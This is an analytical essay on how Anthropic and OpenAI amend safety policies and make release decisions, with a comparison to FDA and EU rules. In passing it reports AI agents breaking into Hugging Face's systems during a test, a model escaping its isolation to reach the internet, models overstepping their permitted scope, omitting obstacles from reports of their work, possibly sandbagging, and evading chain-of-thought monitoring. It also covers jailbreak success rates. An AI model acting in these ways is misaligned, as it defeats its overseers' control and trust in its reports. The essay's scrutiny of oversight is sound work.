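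Anthropic's process for amending the policy makes the timing harder to dismiss. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created to hold itself accountable. The process has no equivalent of the drug-trial rule that stops people who have seen interim results from changing the plan, and a week before a model's release, a chief executive will usually know its test results.

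Even if Anthropic complied throughout, the amendment lowered the standard for later models too, which an exception for Opus 4 alone would not have done.

### Had Anthropic defined the next level in time?

A separate dispute on the day of the release concerned Anthropic's 2023 promise to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. The promise was meant to keep Anthropic from writing the next set of criteria when it already had a more dangerous model. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the policy in force for Opus 4 did not publicly define ASL-4.

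An Anthropic spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated. Under the October 2024 revision, the levels described sets of safeguards, and the company no longer had to define future levels in advance. Anthropic later added that its current policy did define the capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests meant to show that a model was approaching the next level, and that these were missing.

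Anthropic had broken the 2023 promise as originally written, but it had also replaced the policy in October 2024, seven months before it released Opus 4. A reader of Obsolete's article noted that Anthropic had substituted a commitment to re-evaluate its thresholds whenever it moved to stricter safeguards. According to its log, Anthropic made that commitment on 31 March 2025, 52 days before the release.

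Obsolete first reported that the version history did not flag the dropped promise, then added that a marked-up copy of the policy, linked from the same page, discussed the change. Obsolete also questioned the Trust's role in the process. TIME had earlier reported that the Trust was due to appoint three of Anthropic's five directors by November 2024, but in May 2025 the company's website listed only four directors.

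### Version 3.0: reports in place of fixed thresholds

Anthropic rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund compare the old and new versions for GovAI, an organisation that researches AI governance.

| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning ahead | Safeguards for two levels beyond current capabilities | Safeguards for the next level only |
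| Safeguards not ready | Implied commitment to pause development and release | No such commitment |
| Security against state attackers | Anthropic's own commitment at higher levels | Recommendation for the whole industry |
| AI research threshold | Automating an entry-level researcher, then dramatic acceleration | Compressing two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| Written case at the research threshold | Required at the lower threshold | Recommendation for the whole industry |

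Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections and promised to maintain at least that level for models that reach its chemical and biological weapons thresholds. It also added Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. The reports, due every three to six months, assess the danger from its released models and some internal ones, and explain why the company is proceeding. The roadmap lists dated goals, which Anthropic describes as ambitious but not binding.

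The company's main reason was that one developer cannot make AI safe by pausing on its own. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while less careful rivals continued, it would lose its lead and could no longer do safety research on the best models. It also argued that the old thresholds gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed one, because admitting it would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

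The second argument fits what Anthropic had published two weeks earlier. On 10 February it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower AI research threshold, but acknowledged that this was becoming harder and more subjective to rule out confidently. It also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Version 3.0 then removed the threshold. This came too late to help Opus 4.6 pass, but it meant Anthropic no longer had to show that later models were below a threshold it already had trouble ruling out.

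Williams and Freund first reacted negatively, mainly because dropping the pause commitment made it more likely that Anthropic would release a model with unacceptable risks. A company that pauses sends a public signal by making a sacrifice. They doubted that there would be the same alarm if a company admitted to unacceptable risk in a report but proceeded anyway. They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without offering more transparency in return.

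Williams and Freund viewed the change more favourably after studying it closely. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and the old policy had an escape clause in a footnote. In the 2023 version, the clause applied only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic later broadened it to cover any rival that was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund thought it was better to drop the commitment openly than to keep it and then use the clause.

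That is a good argument for honesty, but fewer conditions can now stop a release. Under version 2.2, missing safeguards were a reason to stop. A Risk Report has no equivalent of a failed test, because Anthropic can conclude that the risk is high and proceed anyway. Outside review was required only if the model was extremely capable and Anthropic had removed significant parts of the published text. In version 3.2, of 29 April 2026, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust authority to request outside reviews and approve the reviewer.

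The Roadmap goals show how a changing plan can still be checked. On 19 February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for getting past its own weapons filters by 1 January 2027. The method had to find at least as much as all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders who find ways past the filters. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the original wording and records that the company met the goal on 6 October 2026. Readers can therefore confirm that Anthropic did not lower the target afterwards, although Anthropic itself judged whether it had succeeded.

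### A threshold that needed clarifying

The new AI research threshold was ambiguous. "Compressing two years of progress into one" could mean that AI capabilities rise twice as fast, or that AI makes each researcher twice as productive. Productivity could double while capabilities rise by less, because progress also depends on computing power. In version 3.1, of 2 April 2026, Anthropic specified that it meant the rise in capabilities.

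By November the distinction mattered in practice. According to Tech Trenches' critical essay *Same Song, New Ticker*, METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and found capability on well-specified tasks improving about twice as fast as before. METR gave a range of 1.3 to 3 times and attributed around 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. If the pace exactly doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times its earlier level.

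These figures do not show that Anthropic had crossed its threshold. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, which can be faster than progress overall, and the pace in its earlier period may have differed from the pace of 2018 to 2024. But when an estimate is this close to the threshold, the choice of tasks and comparison period can determine whether it counts as crossed. Anthropic would have to set both before the next measurement for the threshold to work as a criterion.

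### The 14-day wait

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a different kind of rule, based on elapsed time. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for laws including "speed limits" on AI systems that help build their successors, and describes Anthropic's own measures as first steps. According to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, Anthropic will wait 14 days after it finishes training a frontier-advancing model before letting that model contribute to research on more capable successors. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt.

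A waiting period avoids some of the difficulty of a capability threshold because nobody has to decide how dangerous the model is before the rule applies. It also covers internal use before a public release, which pre-release reviews can miss. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against delaying only the public release, since a developer can meanwhile use the new model internally to build the next one. Anthropic's rule restricts that internal use, but the reported terms do not delay the release.

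Amodei recommends a much longer wait of 60 to 90 days and says Anthropic may lengthen its own, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. If each model must wait before helping with its successor, a 14-day rule allows at most 26 rounds of self-improvement a year, while a 60- to 90-day rule allows at most four to six.

At the current pace, the shorter wait would cause little delay. Suppose research goes twice as fast with a new model as with the old one, and the next generation needs 120 days of work at the faster speed. During the wait, staff work at half that speed with the old model, so a 14-day wait adds seven days to the project. A wait of 60 to 90 days adds 30 to 45 days. The short wait would matter more if AI shortened the work on a generation to a few weeks.

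Amodei also announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of pre-training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress. He said no safety incident had prompted the decision.

### Can outsiders verify the dates?

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day pre-training begins. The essay also does not commit Anthropic to having anyone check the 14 days or to publishing a record of which jobs used the new model. The company also decides for itself which work counts as safety research, and a project to make models follow instructions more reliably could serve both safety and the next product.

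The objection is weaker for the postponed training. In its October prospectus for a stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk, Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month. Tech Trenches therefore accepts that the company probably did postpone something. It has no comparable evidence for the 14-day wait.

Outside evaluators could supply some of this information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started to receive access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. An evaluator with that access could look at the records of computing jobs. However, thezvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that AI companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Tech Trenches adds that Anthropic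 redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Anthropic could make the start of the 14-day wait easier to check by sending an auditor the SHA-256 hash of the finished checkpoint when training ends. The auditor would not need to see the weights. The 14 days would run from the time the auditor received the hash, so the company could not later choose an earlier start date, and filing late would lengthen the wait.

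A filed hash proves that the checkpoint existed by a certain date, but not that nobody used it. Staff could use the model before the company files the hash, or use a checkpoint saved the previous day, which might be almost as capable but would have a different hash. The rule would therefore have to cover every late checkpoint from the same training process. The software that loads the weights would have to record each file's hash and the purpose of each job, and the auditor would have to compare those records with the filing. The auditor would still need access inside the company, because someone could run a job on computers that keep no such record.

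A mandatory wait also needs an exception for emergencies, or a company facing one may ignore the rule. Anthropic's exemption for security work already covers the most obvious emergency, an attack that the new model could help to repel. The remaining requests would mostly concern capability research, and a company might argue that a rival is about to overtake it. Anthropic's old escape clause expanded in that way. A narrower exception would list the qualifying events, require the company to file its reason with the auditor before anyone uses the model, and expire after a few days. The filing would give the auditor a dated record of the decision, even if the auditor had no power to refuse.

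## OpenAI in 2026: release decisions on three Astra models

Unlike Anthropic's 14-day wait, which depends only on the calendar, OpenAI's release decisions depend on people judging how dangerous a model is and whether its safeguards are good enough. In 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra at the end of that month, and released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. It had fixed its definitions of dangerous capability more than a year earlier, but it set out the safeguards for the most dangerous level only when Astra was close to that level.

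### From test scores to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three capabilities that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the ability to speed up AI research. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack given only a general goal.

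The decision on a new model goes through five steps:

1. Staff run automated tests. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI determines in advance as a sign that the model may have reached High or Critical.
2. They send the results, with anything that affects their interpretation, to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. The group consists of OpenAI leaders from several departments.
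3. The group decides whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. It can first ask for a "deep dive", such as expert testing or a laboratory study.
4. If the model has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report on how the harm could occur and how well each safeguard works. The group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.
5. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the group's recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

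An indicative threshold resembles a pass mark, but nobody has to follow it. Suppose OpenAI sets it at 60% on a hacking test and a model scores 63%. The advisory group can order a deep dive, find that the model had seen some of the answers in training, and conclude that it is below High. If the model scores 57%, the group can conclude that it is below High or ask for more evidence. This flexibility protects OpenAI from faulty tests, which are common. But because the group's judgement has no stated rule, people can't calculate the odds of a wrong decision as they can in the binomial example. The framework also omits the numerical thresholds.

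OpenAI tests capability on a version of the model that almost never refuses for safety reasons, and treats the result as a lower bound on what a determined attacker could get from the model. Later changes to what the released model refuses therefore do not invalidate the capability results, but they can invalidate the results of safeguard tests.

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, appears to have governed all three Astra decisions. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised to "evolve" the framework, and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that the rewriting had begun. But the definition of Critical that OpenAI applied to Astra matches the 2025 text almost word for word, and in November OpenAI still rated GPT-6.2 as High or Critical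 in the same three areas. OpenAI therefore did not move the capability threshold when a model approached it.

### If a rival releases first

OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in one of the three areas if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must meet three conditions:

- OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
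- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

This would be an amendment rather than an exception. Writing the conditions in advance is better than improvising them under competitive pressure, and outsiders would know when the change was made because the company would have to announce it. Anthropic's old escape clause also depended on a rival's conduct. In both cases, the company that wants relief also judges whether it qualifies.

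A rival's release can also influence OpenAI without OpenAI invoking this clause. Under the framework, the advisory group should consider the existing risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The duty to announce a change does not apply to that judgement. A careless release by another company could therefore make OpenAI's safeguards look adequate without anyone formally lowering the requirement. OpenAI did not invoke the clause when it explained why GPT-6 Astra was safe to release.

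### GPT-6 Astra: when OpenAI wrote the Critical safeguards

OpenAI's 2025 framework did not yet specify safeguards and security controls for the Critical level. OpenAI committed to halting further development at that level until it had specified them, and it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI tightened its controls on training in response. Its tests of Astra then gave it a second reason for tighter controls.

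| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's action |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announces that it cannot rule out Critical cyber capability, lists stricter controls and pauses Astra work that does not meet them |
| 18 August | Reports that it has defined stronger security requirements and started to apply them, with many workloads still paused |
| 28 August | Restarts a large training run that it had held back |
| 1 September | Designates Astra as Critical, states what safeguards at that level must achieve, and judges Astra's safeguards sufficient for release |
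| 3 September | Begins the release |

OpenAI published the first list of controls in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), 25 days before the designation. The list included isolated test environments, restricted network access, encryption of the weights and monitoring of everything Astra did as an agent. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on the day of the designation, gave a fuller statement under the heading "Safeguards required for critical capabilities". The safeguards therefore came before or with the formal decision, but after OpenAI had seen Astra's test results.

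Whether OpenAI kept to the 2025 text depends on when the duty to halt began. If it began with the designation on 1 September, OpenAI had specified the safeguards in time. But classifying a model does not change its capabilities, so if Astra already had Critical capabilities in early August, OpenAI should have stopped developing it then. Instead, it paused only the work that fell short of the new controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would "slow down" development until it had the right safeguards, which is weaker than a halt.

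There is a reasonable defence of this, since engineers need to run a model to test its safeguards and a complete stop could have delayed the safety work too. OpenAI also gave safety and alignment work priority when it moved paused workloads to the more secure systems. But it could have written the distinction between safety work and other work into the framework beforehand. It first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February, which gave it about six months' notice that Critical might be next. On 18 August it was still promising to update the framework, and it designated Astra two weeks later, so the update it had expected to make first seems not to have come in time.

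The timing matters because people who write a safeguard standard for a finished model know which safeguards it has and may be tempted to require only those. The new requirements held up OpenAI's own research for weeks, which is evidence that it didn't write the standard purely for convenience. But it might still have required more if it had written the standard a year earlier.

### What OpenAI relied on for the release

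OpenAI required Astra's safeguards to robustly prevent attackers from using the model for Critical-level hacking, and to detect and contain harmful actions the model took on its own. It supported its case on each requirement with comparisons against an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

For the first, it used jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a forbidden request to get the model to answer it. Astra refused 91.5% of them in a set of cybersecurity tests, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. But an attacker can try more than once. If five different jailbreaks each independently have an 8.5% chance of working, at least one works 36% of the time (1 − 0.915⁵). The attacker would still have to get past the filters and account monitoring that OpenAI adds to the model.

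The comparison with older models is also somewhat unfair to them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company's fixed jailbreak tests use prompts written to defeat past GPT models, so those models are expected to score low. To check that Astra had not merely learned to resist familiar attacks, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacking program it had not used in training.

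For the second requirement, OpenAI built a new test from the Hugging Face incident. The test gave each model very hard hacking tasks and left a tempting route into the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to use that route in 56% of the tests that simulated the original conditions, and Astra never did. OpenAI added this test to the evaluation suite late, but it was a good addition because it checked for a failure that had just done real damage, and it could only make the release harder. But as with Fedora's installer crash, passing repeated tests cannot rule out a rare failure.

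OpenAI published no pass mark for either comparison. Outside reviewers can see that Astra did better than its predecessor, but they can't tell whether OpenAI would have stopped the release over a refusal rate of 85% or a single attempted break-in.

OpenAI had a sound reason to change its capability tests. Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark of known software flaws, and OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the material in training. It built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public between June and August 2026. Astra also found two unknown flaws during that test. Experts then watched it break out of a well-protected browser and take full control of an operating system. The Critical designation therefore rested on expert investigation as well as automated scores, as the framework intends.

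### Corrections after the release

The system card for GPT-6 Astra begins with a dated change log. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI clarified which alignment tests it had built after training and added a warning that finding no failures does not prove the model reliable. On 22 September it corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions because it had misconfigured the tests, and it added results on updated versions of some alignment tests.

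Keeping the original results and adding new ones in an appendix lets readers compare the two, as they should be able to when a test suite is repaired. There is no sign that any of these corrections would have changed the decision to release. But each correction came after that decision, so a more serious error would have affected a model already in use.

The card also mentions a limit that outsiders cannot check because OpenAI did not state it. OpenAI's monitors read a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes before it answers, and GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor this way than GPT-5.6 Sol. Researchers measured how well each model could control its reasoning, for example by avoiding certain words on request. With reasoning of about 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text), Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%. A model that can control its reasoning on request may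 also be able to hide a plan in it. OpenAI wrote that it would not accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new evidence that the model was aligned, and that it would share more about its approach in the coming months.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: a release dropped on two grounds

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, although it was better than earlier models in some respects. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model did not quite meet the requirements for staying within its given scope and authority, and also fell short in how it told users about the work it had done. The news agency AFP reported her explanation, and Thanh Niên carried it in Vietnamese in *OpenAI hủy công bố mô hình AI vì lo ngại an toàn*.

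Both problems concern how a model behaves, while the framework's capability thresholds concern what it can do. They are still relevant to the framework because a Safeguards Report can argue that a model follows its instructions and shows few signs of deception. That argument is weaker if the model oversteps its permissions or gives a misleading account of what it did. Such behaviour is especially dangerous in a model that is also good at hacking.

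Jain's explanation included no number for either requirement. Her wording suggests that OpenAI compared the model with a standard and not only with GPT-6 Astra. In November, OpenAI likewise wrote that it holds models back when it needs more time "to meet our safety standards". The public statements are consistent with either an unpublished numerical limit or a judgment by reviewers that the evidence as a whole was inadequate.

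Comparing GPT-6.1 with its predecessor would have been a poor standard, because the result could depend on the choice of test. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra stayed within its authorised scope far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. But AISI reported on 28 September that, in its tests, GPT-6 Astra departed from safety rules more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Both results can be true because the tests differed.

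The decision does show that poor behaviour can now stop a release at OpenAI. In 2025 the company released the GPT-4o update despite doubts among its testers, but it gave up a flagship release, GPT-6.1, over two flaws in behaviour. That sacrifice is stronger evidence of its intentions than a promise would be.

### GPT-6.2 Astra: refusal settings changed after a poor result

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026, covers GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI rated both Critical in cybersecurity. In the first tests, both were easier to jailbreak than GPT-6 Astra. According to a passage that thezvi quotes from the card, OpenAI then adjusted the models' "refusal boundaries for high-risk requests".

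A refusal boundary determines which requests a model should turn down. Jailbreak resistance is the model's ability to keep turning them down when a user disguises them. Widening the boundary to cover more kinds of hacking request can help by leaving attackers fewer openings, but it doesn't necessarily fix weak jailbreak resistance. For example, an attacker who tricks the model by telling it that it works for a security company may get past a wider boundary just as easily.

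This late change was to the release candidate rather than the criteria, so the earlier safeguard results no longer described the model that OpenAI would release. OpenAI's summary of the change does not name the tests it repeated. It needed to repeat the jailbreak tests, tests of whether the model now refused harmless requests, and tests of legitimate security work. OpenAI evidently looked at security work, because *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (Infobae, 2026) reports that the company found both models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted cybersecurity tasks. The report also attributes limits on legitimate research to the stricter settings. thezvi reads the card as showing that the change "partly mitigated" the jailbreak problem.

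The result of a repeated jailbreak test depends on which prompts it uses. Suppose engineers adjust the boundary while looking at 100 jailbreaks, and the model then refuses 98 of those but only 88 of 100 new ones. Combining the two sets would give a refusal rate of 93%, but 88% is the better estimate of how the model will handle attackers. OpenAI had separated familiar from unfamiliar attackers for GPT-6 Astra, and the same method would suit a retest.

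It is also not obvious that OpenAI should have held GPT-6.2 until it had fixed the underlying weakness. Stricter refusals mostly cause security researchers some inconvenience, and OpenAI can loosen them later. Retraining would have been more disruptive, because it would have changed the model's behaviour in other ways and required running the whole suite again. But this argument depends on whether the retest result met a standard that OpenAI had set before it saw the regression.

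### When a model recognises a test

GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being evaluated. A model that recognises an evaluation might deliberately perform badly ("sandbagging") and stay below an indicative threshold that it could exceed. The 2025 framework prescribes either finding a way of testing that overcomes this problem or assuming a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability.

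On OpenAI's biology tests for High capability, GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor, but an outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. SecureBio's results were mixed. In thezvi's view, the model probably detected that it was being tested and deliberately underperformed. That is possible, but testers often get different results simply because they use different questions. OpenAI already applied High safeguards for biology, so the uncertainty mattered mainly for whether the model had reached the Critical level.

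GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. Eleven weeks earlier, OpenAI had written that it would not accept further losses beyond a limit. It may have judged that the new results were within that limit, or that it had the extra evidence of alignment it wanted. Without the number for the limit, readers can't tell which, or whether the limit had changed since September.

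The model was also the first OpenAI released to the public after rating it High in AI self-improvement. At that level the framework requires stronger security but sets no further condition for release. Infobae reports that OpenAI nevertheless checked the model's behaviour and better isolated its research systems before letting more staff use the model.

### Why GPT-6.1 stayed back and GPT-6.2 did not

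GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. For example, a model might report that it had repaired a program without mentioning a test it could not run. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 even though this problem resembles the second reason for dropping GPT-6.1. The company is investigating the cause.

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
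|---|---|---|---|
| Staying within its permitted scope | Better than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's tests | Below OpenAI's requirement | Similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests |
| Reporting on its work | Tests of deception about coding and a broken search tool | Below OpenAI's requirement | More likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit obstacles |
| Decision | Released | Not released | Released |

The entries compare GPT-6.1 with a requirement and GPT-6.2 with another model, so they cannot be put on one scale. Suppose OpenAI's limit for omitted obstacles is 10% of reports, and GPT-6 Astra omits them in 4%. If GPT-6.1 omitted them in 15% and GPT-6.2 in 8%, OpenAI applied the same limit to both. If GPT-6.1 omitted them in 8% and GPT-6.2 in 15%, OpenAI relaxed the limit within two months. Its public statements would be the same in both cases.

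The tests changed as well. The contents list of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* from 3 September has sections called "Coding Deception" and "Broken Search Tool". By 7 October, when OpenAI published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the list included "Blocker Deception", and the November card also has a section with that name. OpenAI may have introduced this test because of what it found in GPT-6.1, which would be sensible. But comparing the three Astra models requires results from the same test on each, under the same settings.

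There are innocent explanations for the different decisions. The first ground alone may have been enough to stop GPT-6.1's release, and GPT-6.2 did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of agents at work. Leaving out an obstacle may also be less serious than whatever GPT-6.1 did. I think the most likely reason is a real improvement in staying within scope. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing GPT-6.1's scores beside those of the other two models, and it has little to lose by doing so because it chose not to release GPT-6.1.

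### Safety reviews at three stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes a process that starts long before the final review. A model moves from research to internal deployment and then to external deployment, and needs a safety review before each move. During research, it runs in isolated systems without live internet access. During internal deployment, employees use it for practical work, and IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* notes that it may have access to the wider internet, internal messages and the company's code. OpenAI then relies more on the model's own behaviour and on monitoring than on isolation.

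Two incidents earlier in the year explain the design. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. Employees saw failures that the existing pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and improved the model before restoring limited access. Internal use can therefore serve as testing, as long as someone adds its findings to the suite before the external review.

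In the other incident, on 20 September, a model in training used a configuration fault to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It also built a system called Control Room, which can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. Isolation can fail during research, so a company that waits until release to review a model may already have taken the risk.

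A staged review works only if the reviewers have criteria for each stage, know which checkpoint passed it, and have a rule for sending a retrained version back. OpenAI describes the criteria as a judgement of whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. It says the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions, whereas under the 2025 framework that group receives a Capabilities Report on every covered model before deployment.

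### Safety cases

OpenAI also reported in November that it had introduced safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers did. The writer of a safety case states a claim, such as "outsiders cannot use this model to attack a hospital's computers", divides it into smaller claims about refusals, filters and monitoring, and attaches evidence to each.

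This structure would help with late changes. When OpenAI changed GPT-6.2's refusal boundaries, a safety case would have shown which claims depended on the old settings. OpenAI would have had to replace the evidence about refusals but could have kept the capability results. Boeing had no such list of dependent documents when it extended MCAS to low speeds.

A safety case can also make an amendment harder to notice. If a test goes badly, a writer can add a reason why the result doesn't matter and leave the conclusion unchanged. NASA's managers did something similar when they cited the second O-ring as grounds for accepting damage to the first. A team can reduce this risk by freezing the main claims, and the results that would refute them, before testing. The team can still revise the argument afterwards, but reviewers will see the revision.

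On 29 September, around the time it dropped GPT-6.1, OpenAI published guidelines for safer reinforcement learning, the stage of training that relies on reward signals. They cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, but not how to write a safety case. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it could not yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Several of OpenAI's recommendations would make the evidence harder to alter or distort. It recommends that developers store records of agents' actions in a form that nobody can edit, and that they hide a model's reasoning from automated graders so that training does not teach the model to disguise it. It also recommends that developers track whether models recognise tests and that they set thresholds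 that block further progress.

The guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment, so OpenAI could not use them to decide what to retest after changing the refusal settings of a model nearly ready for release.

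## Law and regulation: which changes reopen a review

When OpenAI adjusted GPT-6.2's refusal settings, it decided for itself which tests to repeat. US medical device law gives companies less freedom over late changes, and the European Union and California now have rules for developers of the most advanced AI models. Like aviation's rules on the certification basis, these three sets of rules have to cover changes to a product already in use. They also have to address what happens when a company changes its own safety criteria.

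### Medical devices: approving a change in advance

A company usually needs FDA authorisation before selling a medical device in the United States. It generally needs a new one for any later change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. This rule works better for a hip implant, which may stay the same for years, than for a program that its maker wants to retrain every few months.

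In December 2022 Congress added section 515C to the federal law on medical devices. It lets a company submit a "predetermined change control plan" together with its device. If the FDA authorises both, the company can later make the planned changes without a new submission. The FDA's non-binding guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025), explains how to write a plan for a device that uses AI.

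A plan has three parts:

1. **The description of modifications** lists each planned change and how the changed device should perform.
2. **The modification protocol** sets out how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It includes the acceptance criteria that the new version must meet.
3. **The impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the company will reduce the risks.

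The plan can cover updates that software makes automatically. The FDA recommends that test data be independent of training data and generally come from several sites. Changes too small to need a submission stay outside the plan, and the company only has to document them.

### An example: a program that reads chest X-rays

Suppose the FDA has authorised a program that flags possible collapsed lungs on adults' chest X-rays, so that a radiologist looks at those images first. The program works with scanners from two manufacturers. Under the plan, the company may retrain it on images from more hospitals and extend it to a third manufacturer's scanners.

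For either change, the protocol requires a test on 600 new X-rays, 300 of which show a collapsed lung. The new version must flag at least 270 of those 300 (90%) and no more than 30 of the other 300 (10%).

| Later change | Collapsed lungs flagged | False alarms | What the company may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain on images from ten more hospitals | 279 of 300 | 24 of 300 | Release it under the plan |
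| Add the third manufacturer's scanners | 261 of 300 | 20 of 300 | Keep the old version or file a new submission |
| Extend the program to children | 285 of 300 | 15 of 300 | File a new submission, because the plan covers only adults |

The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) explains that a company needs a new submission for any change that the plan leaves out, and for a planned change that misses the acceptance criteria or cannot follow the agreed methods. The children's version therefore needs a new submission even if it scores well. Unlike Fedora's reviewers, who can waive a blocker, the company cannot waive the 90% criterion for the new scanners.

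It could still retrain the failed version and test it again. Repeated attempts let more bad versions pass, so the plan should limit them and require new test images for each.

Section 515C also limits drift from one device to the next. Many devices reach the market because they are substantially equivalent to one that the FDA has already authorised. If the older device has changed under a plan, the new one must be compared with the version from before those changes. Otherwise, a fault introduced by an update that the FDA never reviewed separately could become the standard for other companies. The disadvantage is that if updates raised the older device's detection rate from 91% to 97%, a competitor would only have to match 91%.

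According to the law firm King & Spalding, the FDA recommends that the public summaries of authorised devices describe the planned changes, test methods and acceptance criteria. Where companies follow this advice, outsiders can read the acceptance criteria, which they cannot do for OpenAI's models.

Such a plan would be hard to write for a whole chatbot. The X-ray program has one task, whereas retraining a general model can change behaviour that nobody thought to list, as the GPT-4o update did. A developer could still write a plan for a single component, such as the filter that blocks questions about weapons. The plan could allow weekly updates if each one passed fixed tests for weapons questions the filter misses and harmless questions it blocks. Similarly, a plan for changes to refusal settings could have listed the tests OpenAI had to repeat for GPT-6.2.

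### The EU's binding Act and voluntary Code

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced ones, to assess and reduce those risks. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes a voluntary way to show compliance. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission confirmed that it was adequate for this purpose. A company that does not sign must show compliance by other means, according to the Commission's answers to common questions.

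By September 2026 the Code's signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta was not one of the signatories. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence that a company has complied with the Act.

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out the safety duties. Each signatory must write a framework covering at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation of people. For each of these it must:

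- define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, with at least one tier that its model has not reached
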